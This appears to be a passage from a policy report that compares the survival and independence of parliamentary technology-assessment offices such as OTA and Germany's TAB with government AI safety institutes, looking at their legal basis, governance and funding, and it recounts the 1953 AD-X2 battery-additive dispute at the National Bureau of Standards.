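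In November 2010 the Bureau, parliament's leadership, set up a working group to review three institutes attached to parliament. The Green member left in May 2011, complaining that the others had jumped to the conclusion that the institutes should close. According to the institute's own account in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the Bureau decided on 24 October, with the agreement of every party except the Greens, to end the institute's work by 31 December 2012, on the ground that a parliament should not pay for research that others could do better.

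This resembles the American complaint that OTA duplicated other agencies, but it was probably not the whole reason. Some people interviewed for the 2012 comparison pointed to budget pressure after the financial crisis and to the shift to the right in the 2009 election. Some politicians had also always seen the institute as a project of its main advocates, the Social Democrats and Greens, who had since lost influence. Delvenne and colleagues also trace Flemish technology assessment to those two political families, and argue that people in the field often deny or play down such ties. They were not neutral, since Delvenne had campaigned for a similar body in Wallonia, the French-speaking south. But their point matters for any assessment body, because even a board with members from every party did not stop politicians from associating the institute with the parties that had wanted it.

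The institute had been of some use to parliament. Of its 62 projects, 17 led to recommendations, and members based six resolutions on them, on subjects from genetically modified food to fertility treatment. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research and a significant part of the budget to VITO, a technological research organisation, and staff could move too. Parliament dropped its plan to replace the institute's advice with a committee of members and scientists. Technology assessment continued in Flanders, but parliament no longer had its own assessment body.

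### Germany's TAB

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, argued about technology assessment for 16 years before it acted. According to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*, the Christian Democrats made the first proposal in 1973, while in opposition. Other parties followed, and opposition parties, which had no ministries to advise them, were usually the keenest. By 1989 the Social Democrats wanted a scientific unit inside parliament and the Greens wanted a foundation. The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats outvoted them and chose a smaller scheme, in which parliament would hire an outside research institution. This choice also reassured employers, who feared that a large new body would hold back innovation.

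The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, from its German initials) began in 1990 with a three-year trial, and the Bundestag made the arrangement permanent in 1993. What is now the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run TAB from the start, under contracts that have normally lasted five years since 1993. The Bundestag's normal term is four years, so a contract can outlast the majority that signed it.

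According to the Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung*, TAB was kept outside parliament's administration to reduce the risk of party influence. The Karlsruhe institute appoints the director after consulting the responsible committee, but it may not give TAB instructions on the content of its work for parliament. The director alone chooses the staff. These rules would make it hard to repeat OTA's early trouble with Board members' aides on the payroll.

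Politicians kept control of what TAB studied. Any committee or party group may propose a study. A small group of rapporteurs, one from each party group, then prepares the decision by consensus, and a third of the full committee can block a proposal. In early 2010 TAB received more than 60 requests from almost every committee. It merged many of them into a list of 13 topics, but left about half of the questions unanswered for lack of staff and money. Its budget, about €2 million a year, had not risen for years.

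TAB's main political test came in 1998, when the Social Democrats and Greens won a majority. Both had wanted a different kind of body in 1989 and could now have created one. They left TAB alone because it worked well enough for every party and they did not want to endanger that agreement. In Washington, by contrast, a new majority had closed the Office of Technology Assessment three years earlier. Agreement on TAB has held since then. KIT's *Technology Assessment* (2023) reports that the decision to renew the contract until 2028 was unanimous. The rapporteurs who took over in 2025 come from parties as far apart as The Left and the far-right AfD, according to TAB's *Constructive working meeting with the rapporteurs group on Technology Assessment* (2025).

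Ganzevles and van Est's German contributors concede that the consensus can keep the most contentious subjects off the list. The committee also approves each final report. In its latest activity report, TAB (2026) describes discussing drafts on shipping and plastic waste with the rapporteurs before the committee accepted them. This procedure gives politicians a reason to read the reports, but also a chance to soften or delay them. TAB can still be blunt. In January 2025 it published a short study of nuclear fusion, which many politicians support, and concluded that no significant contribution to Germany's energy transition or climate goals was in sight.

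### The Netherlands, Britain and the Government Accountability Office

The Rathenau Institute began in 1986 as the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment. The national academy of sciences houses it and the education ministry funds it, but its own board sets its programme. Flemish members of parliament visited it when they were planning their own institute. In 2004 it added a department that studies the research system itself, which gave it a second group of users. The institute has chosen its own subjects and kept its funding for decades, so the Danish Board's freedom over its agenda can't by itself explain why Denmark withdrew the grant.

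Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology started in 1989 on donations and had to prove itself before Parliament took over the cost in 1993. Parliament made the office permanent in 2001. Its board includes members of both Houses and outside scientists and engineers. The office is best known for four-page briefings, which are quicker to write and read than OTA's reports. These briefings cannot replace a full assessment, but they reach members who have no committee to commission one.

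The American unit developed within the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an audit agency called the General Accounting Office until 2004. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the unit produced 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019. OTA had produced about 750 publications of all kinds in roughly two decades. In 2019 Congress told GAO to set up a dedicated office for science and technology, and GAO planned to expand its team from 49 analysts to 140, which would make it about as large as OTA was allowed to be.

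In the same year, the House voted $6 million to reopen OTA, but the final budget law left the money out. A study Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on how government works, recommended strengthening the existing agencies instead. The study did not evaluate reopening OTA, because Congress had been building up the audit agency's unit since 2002. The unit has probably made OTA's return less likely.

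The American unit has no bipartisan board of its own and depends for protection on its parent, the federal audit agency. The president cannot dismiss the agency's head, the Comptroller General, who serves a single 15-year term. The agency also has a legal right to federal departments' records. These rules protect the agency as a whole, but its head could still shrink the assessment unit without asking Congress to close it.

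### Survival and independence

The bodies that lasted all belong to a larger organisation, whether a research institute, an academy, a parliament's administration or an audit agency. OTA, the Danish Board and the Flemish institute stood more or less alone, each with its own name and small budget. Politicians could close one of them and save a visible sum without upsetting anyone who depended on a larger organisation. Having a host fits the pattern of survival better than any single rule in the bodies' statutes.

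The pattern still rests on only seven cases, and it is easy to find some pattern in so few. The two European closures were also not fully separate events, since both came in the same autumn, when governments across Europe were looking for savings. Having a host also carries risks, because the host may keep an assessor open while its managers decide how many people work there and what they have time for.

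Survival is also a poor measure of independence, because a body may last for decades by never reporting anything unwelcome, and one that does report unwelcome findings may close. The published accounts of the European bodies contain nothing like the Pentagon's demand that OTA withdraw its missile defence paper, so they reveal little about how those bodies behaved under direct pressure. The European cases are better evidence of how an assessment body stays open than of how it keeps its reporting honest. Most of the evidence on honesty comes from OTA.

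### Nine safeguards

These cases suggest nine safeguards. The evidence is strongest for shared governance, several commissioners, secure funding and users who will defend the body. A fixed term for the head, a right to publish and legal access to information are each supported mainly by one case.

1. A founding statute. Denmark is the best example. The need for a repealing law gave the Board's supporters seven months in which to protest and negotiate, and they came away with a foundation. But a statute does not supply money. OTA's is still in force, and the Flemish decree did not prevent closure. TAB has lasted on an addition to the Bundestag's rules of procedure and a contract. A statute mainly buys time.

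2. Governance shared between parties. OTA's evenly split Board and TAB's rapporteurs both made it hard for one party to direct the work. TAB's rule is stricter, because the rapporteurs seek consensus, and it survived a change of majority. The Flemish board also included every party and could not save the institute. Sharing control protects an assessor from capture by one side better than it protects it from indifference on all sides.

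3. A head with a fixed term. The Comptroller General's 15 years are the only strong example, and they protect the head of a whole audit agency. OTA's six-year term did not keep its first two directors in office. A term is worth little unless the law also limits the grounds for dismissal.

4. Several possible commissioners. TAB takes requests from all committees and party groups, and the Bundestag's own evaluation in 2010 counted this among the reasons for its success. OTA worked mostly for committee chairmen and lost its best customers in a single election. The comparison is persuasive, though the Flemish institute also accepted requests from any committee and still closed.

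5. Secure money. OTA, the Danish Board and the Flemish institute all depended on yearly decisions by politicians, and all three lost their funding that way. Some of the survivors have yearly budgets too, so annual funding is a weakness and not a death sentence. TAB's five-year contract makes a sudden cut harder. The Flemish institute's caution is a further argument for this safeguard, because it suggests that insecure money can affect an assessor long before anyone cuts it. Outside income kept the Danish Board alive, but it replaced dependence on parliament with dependence on clients.

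6. A right to publish. The Danish law came closest, since it made informing the public one of the Board's purposes. OTA's freedom to publish did not stop the Pentagon from delaying its missile defence report. TAB's reports need the committee's approval first. None of these bodies had an unconditional right to publish on a fixed date, so nobody knows how well one would work.

7. Legal access to information. This rests on OTA, whose right to data from executive departments did not override secrecy. The European bodies relied mostly on published research, outside experts and interviews, and so had less need of it. An assessor that studies something only its owner can examine would need it far more.

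8. Conflict-of-interest rules with balanced review. OTA had both, and the Danish Board promised to include opposing experts in its project groups. The evidence that this safeguard works comes mainly from OTA's trouble over Carter's missile defence paper, which had skipped the usual panel.

9. Users who will defend the body. Every case supports this, with one qualification: the users need a say in the decision about money. The Danish Board had admirers in universities, unions, industry and foreign parliaments, but none of them was at the table on 15 November 2011. OTA had a majority of the House behind it and lost in a small conference committee. TAB's rapporteurs, by contrast, sit on the committee that decides whether to renew its contract. No legislature can create such loyalty by law, although it can give more of its members a reason to use the work.

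## Where do AI safety institutes sit, and who can give them orders?

OTA had a founding law, a board split evenly between two parties and a director with a six-year term. The AI safety institutes have much less formal protection. Of the seven compared here, only the EU and South Korean bodies are provided for in legislation. None appears to have a governing board divided between political parties, or a head whom ministers can dismiss only on stated grounds.

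All seven institutes depend on the executive, but some sit further from a minister than others. For Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, the table mostly describes how governments set up the institutes in 2024, so some details may have changed.

| Institute | Where it sits | Place in legislation | Who chooses the head | Board | Who sets the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None | Commerce Secretary and NIST's leadership | None of its own; NIST has an advisory committee | White House and Commerce Secretary |
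| UK | A directorate of the science and technology department | None | The government | Advisory only | Ministers and the institute's directors |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | AI Act (2024) | The Commission | Advisory: member states and a scientific panel | The AI Act and the Commission |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | None | The agency, with the government | A council of ministries | Ministries jointly |
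| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state body | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | The host institute | The host's | Science ministry and host |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | None | The university | The host's | The university centre, with the government |
| Canada | Innovation ministry, with research at two other bodies | None | The ministry | Advisory only | The ministry for some projects, researchers for others |

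### The United States

The director of the US institute answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the president. The Senate confirms the Secretary and the head of NIST, but not the institute's director. Congress has funded the institute but had still not formally authorised it in June 2026, as FedScoop noted. The executive can therefore rename the institute, move it or change its work without anyone else's approval. In 2025, the Commerce Secretary renamed it and shifted its emphasis to the potential of commercial AI simply by announcing the changes, as Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* describes.

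Its agenda comes largely from the White House. In December 2025 the institute was recruiting experts to help it carry out seventeen tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. The following March, NIST (2026) presented the institute's five focus areas to NIST's advisory committee, including the adoption of AI throughout the American economy and shaping "the international environment" so that other countries adopt American AI.

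The institute must also represent the United States abroad in opposing what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty can conflict with its testing work, because a finding that an American model was dangerous would give foreign regulators an argument for the rules the institute is supposed to oppose. OTA never had to combine its assessments with advocacy of this kind.

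A bill in Congress would give the institute a legal basis without changing who commands it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The first draft of the bill, the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would keep the institute in NIST and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. It does not set a fixed term for the director, limit the director's dismissal or create a board. The arrangement would expire after five years, and the Secretary could study whether to move the institute out of NIST.

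The bill would, however, write the institute's duties into law, so the Secretary could not drop one without Congress's agreement. The Secretary would have to send two congressional committees a yearly report on the institute's budget, goals and priorities. The director would gain a place in any White House interagency discussion of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

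Legislators could also shape the agenda when writing the bill. The House Science Committee accepted Democratic amendments that added work on standards for AI agents, explaining how models reach their answers, and AI systems that do AI research. Members withdrew another amendment that would have added child safety assessments.

The bill had apparently not become law by late autumn. Obernolte had also included the institute in a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Almost nobody on the committee objected to giving the institute a statute, but overriding state laws is far more contentious and could sink the statute too. Meanwhile, the administration renamed the institute again, using a different name from the one in Obernolte's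 bill.

### Britain

The AI Security Institute calls itself a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A directorate is an internal division, with no legal existence apart from its department. Ministers set up the institute without an Act of Parliament and could close it in the same way.

In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied for the government, in *AI Security Institute*, that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point where people use them. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British policy in *Guardrails for growth*. The exchange and the report both concerned power over companies. A law could also protect the institute from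 ministers without giving it power over anyone, but this idea seems to have attracted less interest.

The institute's directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. In September 2026, Jade Leung became its vice-chair and, at the same time, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She therefore helps to lead the institute while advising the government that receives its assessments. The announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), came from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and from a technology minister, but not from the institute's own department. Prime ministers evidently take a close interest in the institute, regardless of which department it formally belongs to.

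The institute's department may be changing. At the end of November 2026 the institute's website still put it in the science department, but the Commons report published earlier that month refers to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which suggests a merger. A prime minister can merge departments without a new Act, so the institute could get a different minister and sit alongside different teams without a vote on either change.

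### The other institutes

The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis. The Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, and the AI Act later gave it duties. However, the Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office has no separate existence, and its head is a Commission official. Representatives of the member states and a panel of independent scientists advise it, but neither group can give it orders. As Iyer explains, the Office regulates the whole EU market for AI. Its duties protect it, because the Commission can't drop those the Act imposes unless the European Parliament and the member states amend the Act.

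Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act provides that the science minister "may" operate an AI safety research institute, and lists what it would do. This gives the existing institute a legal basis, but a minister who stopped operating it would not obviously break the law.

Japan, Singapore and Canada founded their institutes by government decision. Japan's belongs to a public agency that promotes information technology. A council of ministries coordinates the institute's work, so no single minister can direct it alone, but the economy minister sets the agency's objectives. Singapore's government gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, whose staff are university employees. In Canada, the innovation ministry houses the institute, the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses, and CIFAR, a research charity, funds projects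 that scientists propose.

A minister can less easily give an institute's staff direct instructions if its host is outside the ministry. Judging by the older assessment bodies, an outside host may also help an institute survive. But a minister can still influence the host through its budget and objectives, and there seems to be no public case of one of these hosts having to defend an unwelcome test result.

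### What the executive offers an institute

The main benefit is access to secrets. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The US institute works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), describes similar links between the UK institute and the national security community. OTA, by contrast, depended on the Pentagon's cooperation. The US institute benefits less than it might, because NIST gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations. Obernolte's bill would let it arrange classified ones too.

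An institute inside the executive can also start work quickly, because it doesn't need the committee request and Board approval that came before a full OTA study.

The comparative study that Iyer summarises found that government status also gives the institutes more leverage over developers who are unwilling to cooperate. It may help with recruitment too. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK institute with bringing leading technical specialists into government for less than companies pay. These specialists might have been harder to attract to a parliamentary office that wrote reports and never worked with unreleased models.

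Finally, the institute's warnings can reach people able to act on them. In late November 2026 the UK institute's directors wrote directly to the prime minister and published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). People who write parliamentary reports can rarely expect a prime minister to read them.

### What it costs

The drawback is that a minister can redirect the work without a vote. The technology secretary announced the renaming of Britain's institute at a conference in Munich. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the responsible Commons committee to explain the decision, saying that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

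Legislators also have trouble getting the UK institute's attention. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In September the committee complained to de Zoete that its request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The institute had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. This was more likely careless than defiant, but OTA could not have treated a committee this way, because committees were its clients.

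When a body answers to more than one political party, as OTA did, it is harder for any one party to suppress a finding. Opponents of the current government also get a source of facts that it does not control. By contrast, everyone who can give orders to an institute in the executive ultimately serves the same government.

But legislators cannot be relied on to defend careful testing. They have constituents and favourite industries to please, and the US Congress closed OTA. Companies might also be more reluctant to give unreleased models to an office that answered to hundreds of politicians.

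Institutes that run tests before release are probably better placed inside the executive, because the work depends on secrecy and speed. The executive provides these through security clearances, specialist colleagues and short lines of communication. Ministers don't also need the power to dismiss an institute's head without giving a reason, or to decide which risks its staff may examine. Governments could keep the institutes in the executive and limit those powers by law. The American and British governments have instead relied on custom and on the standing of the scientists involved.

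### The battery additive affair

NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. In 1947 a California businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling AD-X2, a powder of sodium and magnesium sulphates that he claimed could double or triple the life of a car battery. The bureau had tested similar products since the 1920s and told anyone who asked that they did not work. Ritchie asked it to exempt AD-X2 from this judgment, but it refused, tested the powder and found no effect. *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024) recounts the dispute in APS News, which is published by the American Physical Society, a participant in the dispute.

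Ritchie had better political connections than most sellers of battery powders, and by early 1952, 29 members of Congress had contacted the bureau about AD-X2. In May its new director, Allen Astin, personally supervised another test, using a procedure that Ritchie had said would prove the product's worth. Astin later testified that even Ritchie could not tell the treated batteries from the untreated ones.

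Many customers were nevertheless convinced that AD-X2 worked. According to the historian Martin (2025), the bureau's scientists attributed this to the instructions, which told users to clean the battery's terminals, top up the fluid and charge it slowly. These steps can revive a weak battery without any powder.

In early 1953 the new Republican administration made Sinclair Weeks Commerce Secretary. Weeks had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it, and he wanted to show support for small business. He persuaded the postmaster general to suspend a fraud order that stopped Ritchie from trading by mail. On 24 March one of his assistant secretaries asked Astin, who had not yet met Weeks, to resign.

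Weeks accused the bureau of ignoring "the play of the market place" and said more generally that it was "my responsibility as long as I hold the office I have". Physics Today reported at the time that Weeks and his associates had told journalists they would have replaced Astin even without the dispute. But Weeks's public statement was almost entirely about the battery powder, and scientists took the dismissal as punishment for a test result.

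Weeks's Department of Commerce also controlled what the National Bureau of Standards could publish in its own defence. The bureau's *Report on Battery Additives*, dated 16 April 1953, carries a notice that only the department may release it.

Enrico Fermi, then president of the American Physical Society, quickly helped to organise a protest, and other scientific societies joined in. Nearly 400 of the bureau's scientists said they would leave with Astin. Members of its visiting committee, which Congress had created to oversee the bureau and report to the Secretary, privately urged Weeks to reconsider. Martin found that these members had first thought of using the row to install a director they liked better, and defended Astin only when they saw what was at stake.

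On 17 April Weeks partly gave way and let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests and the bureau's work in general.

In June Astin testified for two days before a Senate committee on small business. Its Republican chairman, Edward Thye, could not believe that thousands of businessmen had repeatedly bought a useless product. He asked why the bureau trusted its laboratory over mechanics who had used the powder in real vehicles. Astin answered that a laboratory test was more practical because it removed the other things that might affect a battery. He was right, but he did not persuade the committee, which concluded that the question remained open, although Thye came to like him.

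The Academy's committee of eleven scientists reported that autumn. It called the bureau's tests "excellent" and supported the finding that AD-X2 was "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). Weeks kept Astin and, Time reported, now called him "a key official" and a member of his team. Astin remained director until 1969.

Ritchie also did well. The Post Office permanently cancelled the fraud order, partly because the Senate committee had called the powder's value an open question. Weeks never admitted that the bureau had been right.

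### How much protection a reputation gives

Astin got his job back because people outside the department were ready to fight for him. No law stopped Weeks from removing him, and the evidence about batteries convinced few of the politicians. Martin calls the outcome "a political and institutional victory". Because the bureau was well regarded, scientists were angry at the dismissal, the threat of resignations was damaging, and Weeks could retreat respectably by handing the question to the Academy.

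It also helped that Astin was reserved and showed little interest in politics. The bureau had the same reputation under his predecessor, the physicist Edward Condon, but Condon was an outspoken liberal at the height of the Red Scare. No comparable campaign saved him, and he resigned in 1951. According to NIST's own history, legislators were so preoccupied with his views on disarmament that he could no longer represent the bureau's programmes to them effectively.

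Condon's case also suggests that an institute would not necessarily face less political pressure if it answered to a legislature. The pressure on him came from Congress, and members of Congress spent years pressing Ritchie's case before Weeks took it up. In June 1953 the physicist Gaylord Harnwell argued in Physics Today that the government should make the bureau an independent agency if its place in the Commerce Department exposed it to commercial pressure. That never happened, and the US institute's director now works under the same department as Astin did.

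The US institute could count on less help than Astin had. It is small and three years old, while the bureau was half a century old in 1953 and much of American industry relied on its measurements. Scientists broadly agreed about battery additives, but methods for testing AI are new and testers disagree about what a result means. A company whose model behaved dangerously in a government test could also easily revive Thye's objection by replying that millions of customers use the model every day without trouble.

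A threat to resign might also have less effect. AI specialists can easily find better-paid work, often at the companies they test, and an administration that wanted fewer tests might be glad to see them go. An outside review like the Academy's, which took about six months, would be too slow to settle a dispute over a model about to go on sale.

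## Who pays for the institutes, and how secure is the money?

Sinclair Weeks caused an uproar when he tried to remove Allen Astin. A minister who wanted less testing today could avoid an uproar by cutting an institute's budget and not replacing staff who leave. How easy that would be depends on who sets the budget and whether a cut needs a vote.

The US institute's budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026. OTA's budget was about $22 million in 1995, when a dollar bought roughly twice as much. Both governments now want to spend more on their institutes, but the American increase still needs Congress's approval.

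### The American budget

Congress funds NIST through a yearly act that also covers the rest of the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and several science agencies (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, 2026). NIST received about $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The explanatory statement that came with the act, as quoted by the budget news service Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" for work through the US institute.

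The first figure is a minimum and the second is a maximum, so NIST could spend none of the $10 million on the institute and still follow Congress's instructions. Explanatory statements are also not normally binding law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children, because the agency had paid for it from a lump sum whose use Congress had not restricted by statute. If Congress notices that an agency has ignored its wishes, it can punish the agency by cutting its funding the next year.

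Officials can also reduce the institute's share before and after Congress votes. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a briefing by two NIST officials, sets out the yearly timetable. NIST sends its request to the Commerce Department, which sends it on to the White House budget office. After the president signs the appropriation, NIST's spending plan goes through another "Executive Branch review".

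Gates and Szakal put the institute's current budget at $11 million, slightly above Congress's ceiling. They do not explain the difference, but NIST may have added money from its other AI work. The administration has requested $28 million for fiscal 2027.

Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the institute in law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that he called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts. Even the $100 million would only have been an authorisation, which permits Congress to spend money but does not supply any.

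The administration's request would expand the institute but cut the laboratory programmes of its host, NIST, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House version would cut them slightly further. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the Senate bill, gives $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole and no figure for the institute. A host agency can protect a small body, but if the agency is losing money, its managers may come to see the newcomer as competing with its established laboratories. For now, NIST lists AI among the fields it intends to protect.

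Fiscal 2027 began in October without a full budget. The current stopgap law expires on 11 December, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a November 2026 analysis by an advocacy group, the Stand Up for Science Foundation. Stopgap laws usually keep agencies at about the previous year's spending, so the institute cannot yet count on the larger sum. The foundation also describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend their appropriations. The Senate's bills would require agencies to report more about their spending plans, which would make a quiet cut easier to detect but would not necessarily prevent it.

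### The British budget

Britain sets departments' budgets for several years at a time in a spending review. The 2025 review gave the UK institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then published a breakdown that planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025). The department described this as money to maintain current operations, but a flat sum buys less each year as prices rise.

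Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used an exchange rate at which £60 million is about $80 million, which matches the Associated Press's ratio. That ratio leaves out an additional £120 million for the institute, which HM Treasury had just announced in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026). The increase was part of a package worth more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). The Treasury did not say over what period the £120 million would be paid. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year.

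The institute had more than 100 technical staff by July 2026 (DSIT 2026). Gates and Szakal give no headcount for the US institute, but its $11 million budget could not support a team of that size for long. Divided among 100 people, it comes to $110,000 each, with nothing left for computing, offices or pensions.

A multi-year budget lets an institute hire people and plan research without wondering each year whether its funding will continue. CaSE, a group that campaigns for British science, welcomed the first multi-year research budget since 2022 for this reason in its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025). But the £240 million is not guaranteed. DSIT called the yearly sums "a guide" in the document that set them out, and said it would move money between years and "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected".

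Parliament approves the department's spending every year, but it votes on large totals, and £60 million is about 0.4% of the department's planned research budget. A minister could therefore cut the institute's funding without a separate vote in Parliament. Members might learn of the cut only from the department's accounts, and those for the year to March 2026 were published in July. A new government could replace the whole settlement with its own.

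### How far the money goes

AI companies spend on a much larger scale than the institutes. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The US institute's $10 million would cover that much AI use for about 17 researchers, if it spent nothing on salaries. The $28 million the administration has requested would cover about 47, and the UK institute's £60 million about 134.

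This comparison indicates only scale. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, and a developer may let an institute test a model for free. But a careful test of an AI agent can involve running it many times on long tasks, so the cost of using models affects how much an institute can find out. An institute that cannot pay has to run fewer tests or rely on free access from the developer.

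### Money from outside government

The UK institute also runs a grant fund, the Alignment Project, to which companies contribute, including some whose models the institute tests. The fund supports research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as people intend. The government's original grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, put the fund at £15 million. The fund's first backers included the British and Canadian institutes, two British research funders, several philanthropic groups, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

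OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project in February 2026. A government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million and the enlarged fund at more than £27 million. It did not give separate sums for the other donors, which include Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund offers up to £1 million per project, and occasionally more.

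The UK institute oversees the selection, and OpenAI has said its money will not influence which projects win, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, advise on the fund's direction. One works for Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but the press release lists only his post at Carnegie Mellon University. The government should have disclosed his board seat in an announcement about OpenAI's money, although none of this shows that anyone has steered a grant towards a donor's interests.

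The donors cannot directly change a test result through this fund, because the grants support outside researchers and do not pay for the institute's tests. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund and less than a tenth of the institute's budget for one year, so the institute could keep testing without it. Donors could more plausibly influence which subjects are researched. A company has more reason to pay for research that makes its products more reliable than for research that might show a profitable product to be unsafe. The institute might also hesitate to embarrass a donor shortly before asking for another contribution, though there is no public evidence that it has.

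The companies have promised more to another British body. The Treasury's October announcement included up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of AI models) from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which the government is contributing £100 million. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and is separate from the UK institute, so the credits cannot directly affect a safety test. They probably cost the companies much less than their face value. But if the lab used all of them, the two companies would supply two-thirds of its resources, valued at list price, which would give ministers a reason to avoid disputes with either.

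An early dispute in the United States was about money NIST planned to give out. In December 2023, members of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund AI safety research by outside groups. The expected recipients included RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. The members asked how NIST would choose whom to fund, and they doubted the quality of some research in the field, which had not been peer reviewed.

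RAND had taken money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI. A private donor could therefore have helped shape research that NIST relied on, even if it gave NIST no money. This influence would have been indirect, because NIST's staff would still have decided which methods to adopt and how to interpret the results. But the members' complaint was reasonable, because an open competition with published criteria would have let outsiders judge whether NIST had picked RAND for its expertise or its connections.

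In both countries, the government has more opportunity than any donor to influence an institute's findings, because it provides most of the money and can say what it is for. Gates and Szakal's reasons for the $28 million include "global adoption of American AI" and the study of leading Chinese models. The staff could conduct each test honestly and still give a lopsided picture if the budget paid for many more tests of Chinese models than of American ones.

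### How quietly could the money stop?

OTA lost its funding even though its statute remained in force, but its opponents had to win public votes to do this. The AI institutes could lose their funding with much less public debate.

| Funding | Who can cut it | Does a cut need a vote? | When outsiders would probably find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA: its own yearly appropriation | Congress | Yes | Before the cut |
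| US institute: a share of NIST's yearly appropriation | Congress, NIST, the Commerce Department or the White House | Only if Congress makes it | When NIST reports its spending, or when staff talk |
| UK institute: part of a department's four-year plan | Ministers and the Treasury | No separate vote | When the department changes its plans or publishes its accounts |
| TAB: a contract, normally for five years | The Bundestag | Yes, at renewal | Before the contract ends |

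The US institute has the least secure funding. No statute establishes it, its money comes a year at a time, and Congress has set a maximum for its budget but no minimum. The UK institute's funding is more secure, mainly because the government has published a budget figure for each year to 2029/30. A minister who cut the budget would have to explain the shortfall to anyone who compared the accounts with the plan.

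The other institutes have had some multi-year support too. In its 2024 budget, Canada's federal government promised its institute C$50 million over five years. The EU AI Office draws on the EU's general budget, whose spending limits run for seven years. The Commission also has to pay for the duties the AI Act imposes.

Being a small part of a host agency's budget gives an institute some protection. Cutting $11 million from NIST would not give politicians the symbolic saving that closing OTA did. A host can also cover a shortfall from its other funds, as NIST may already have done with the extra million. But neither advantage protects an institute from cuts by its own department, which knows where the institute's money sits in the budget.

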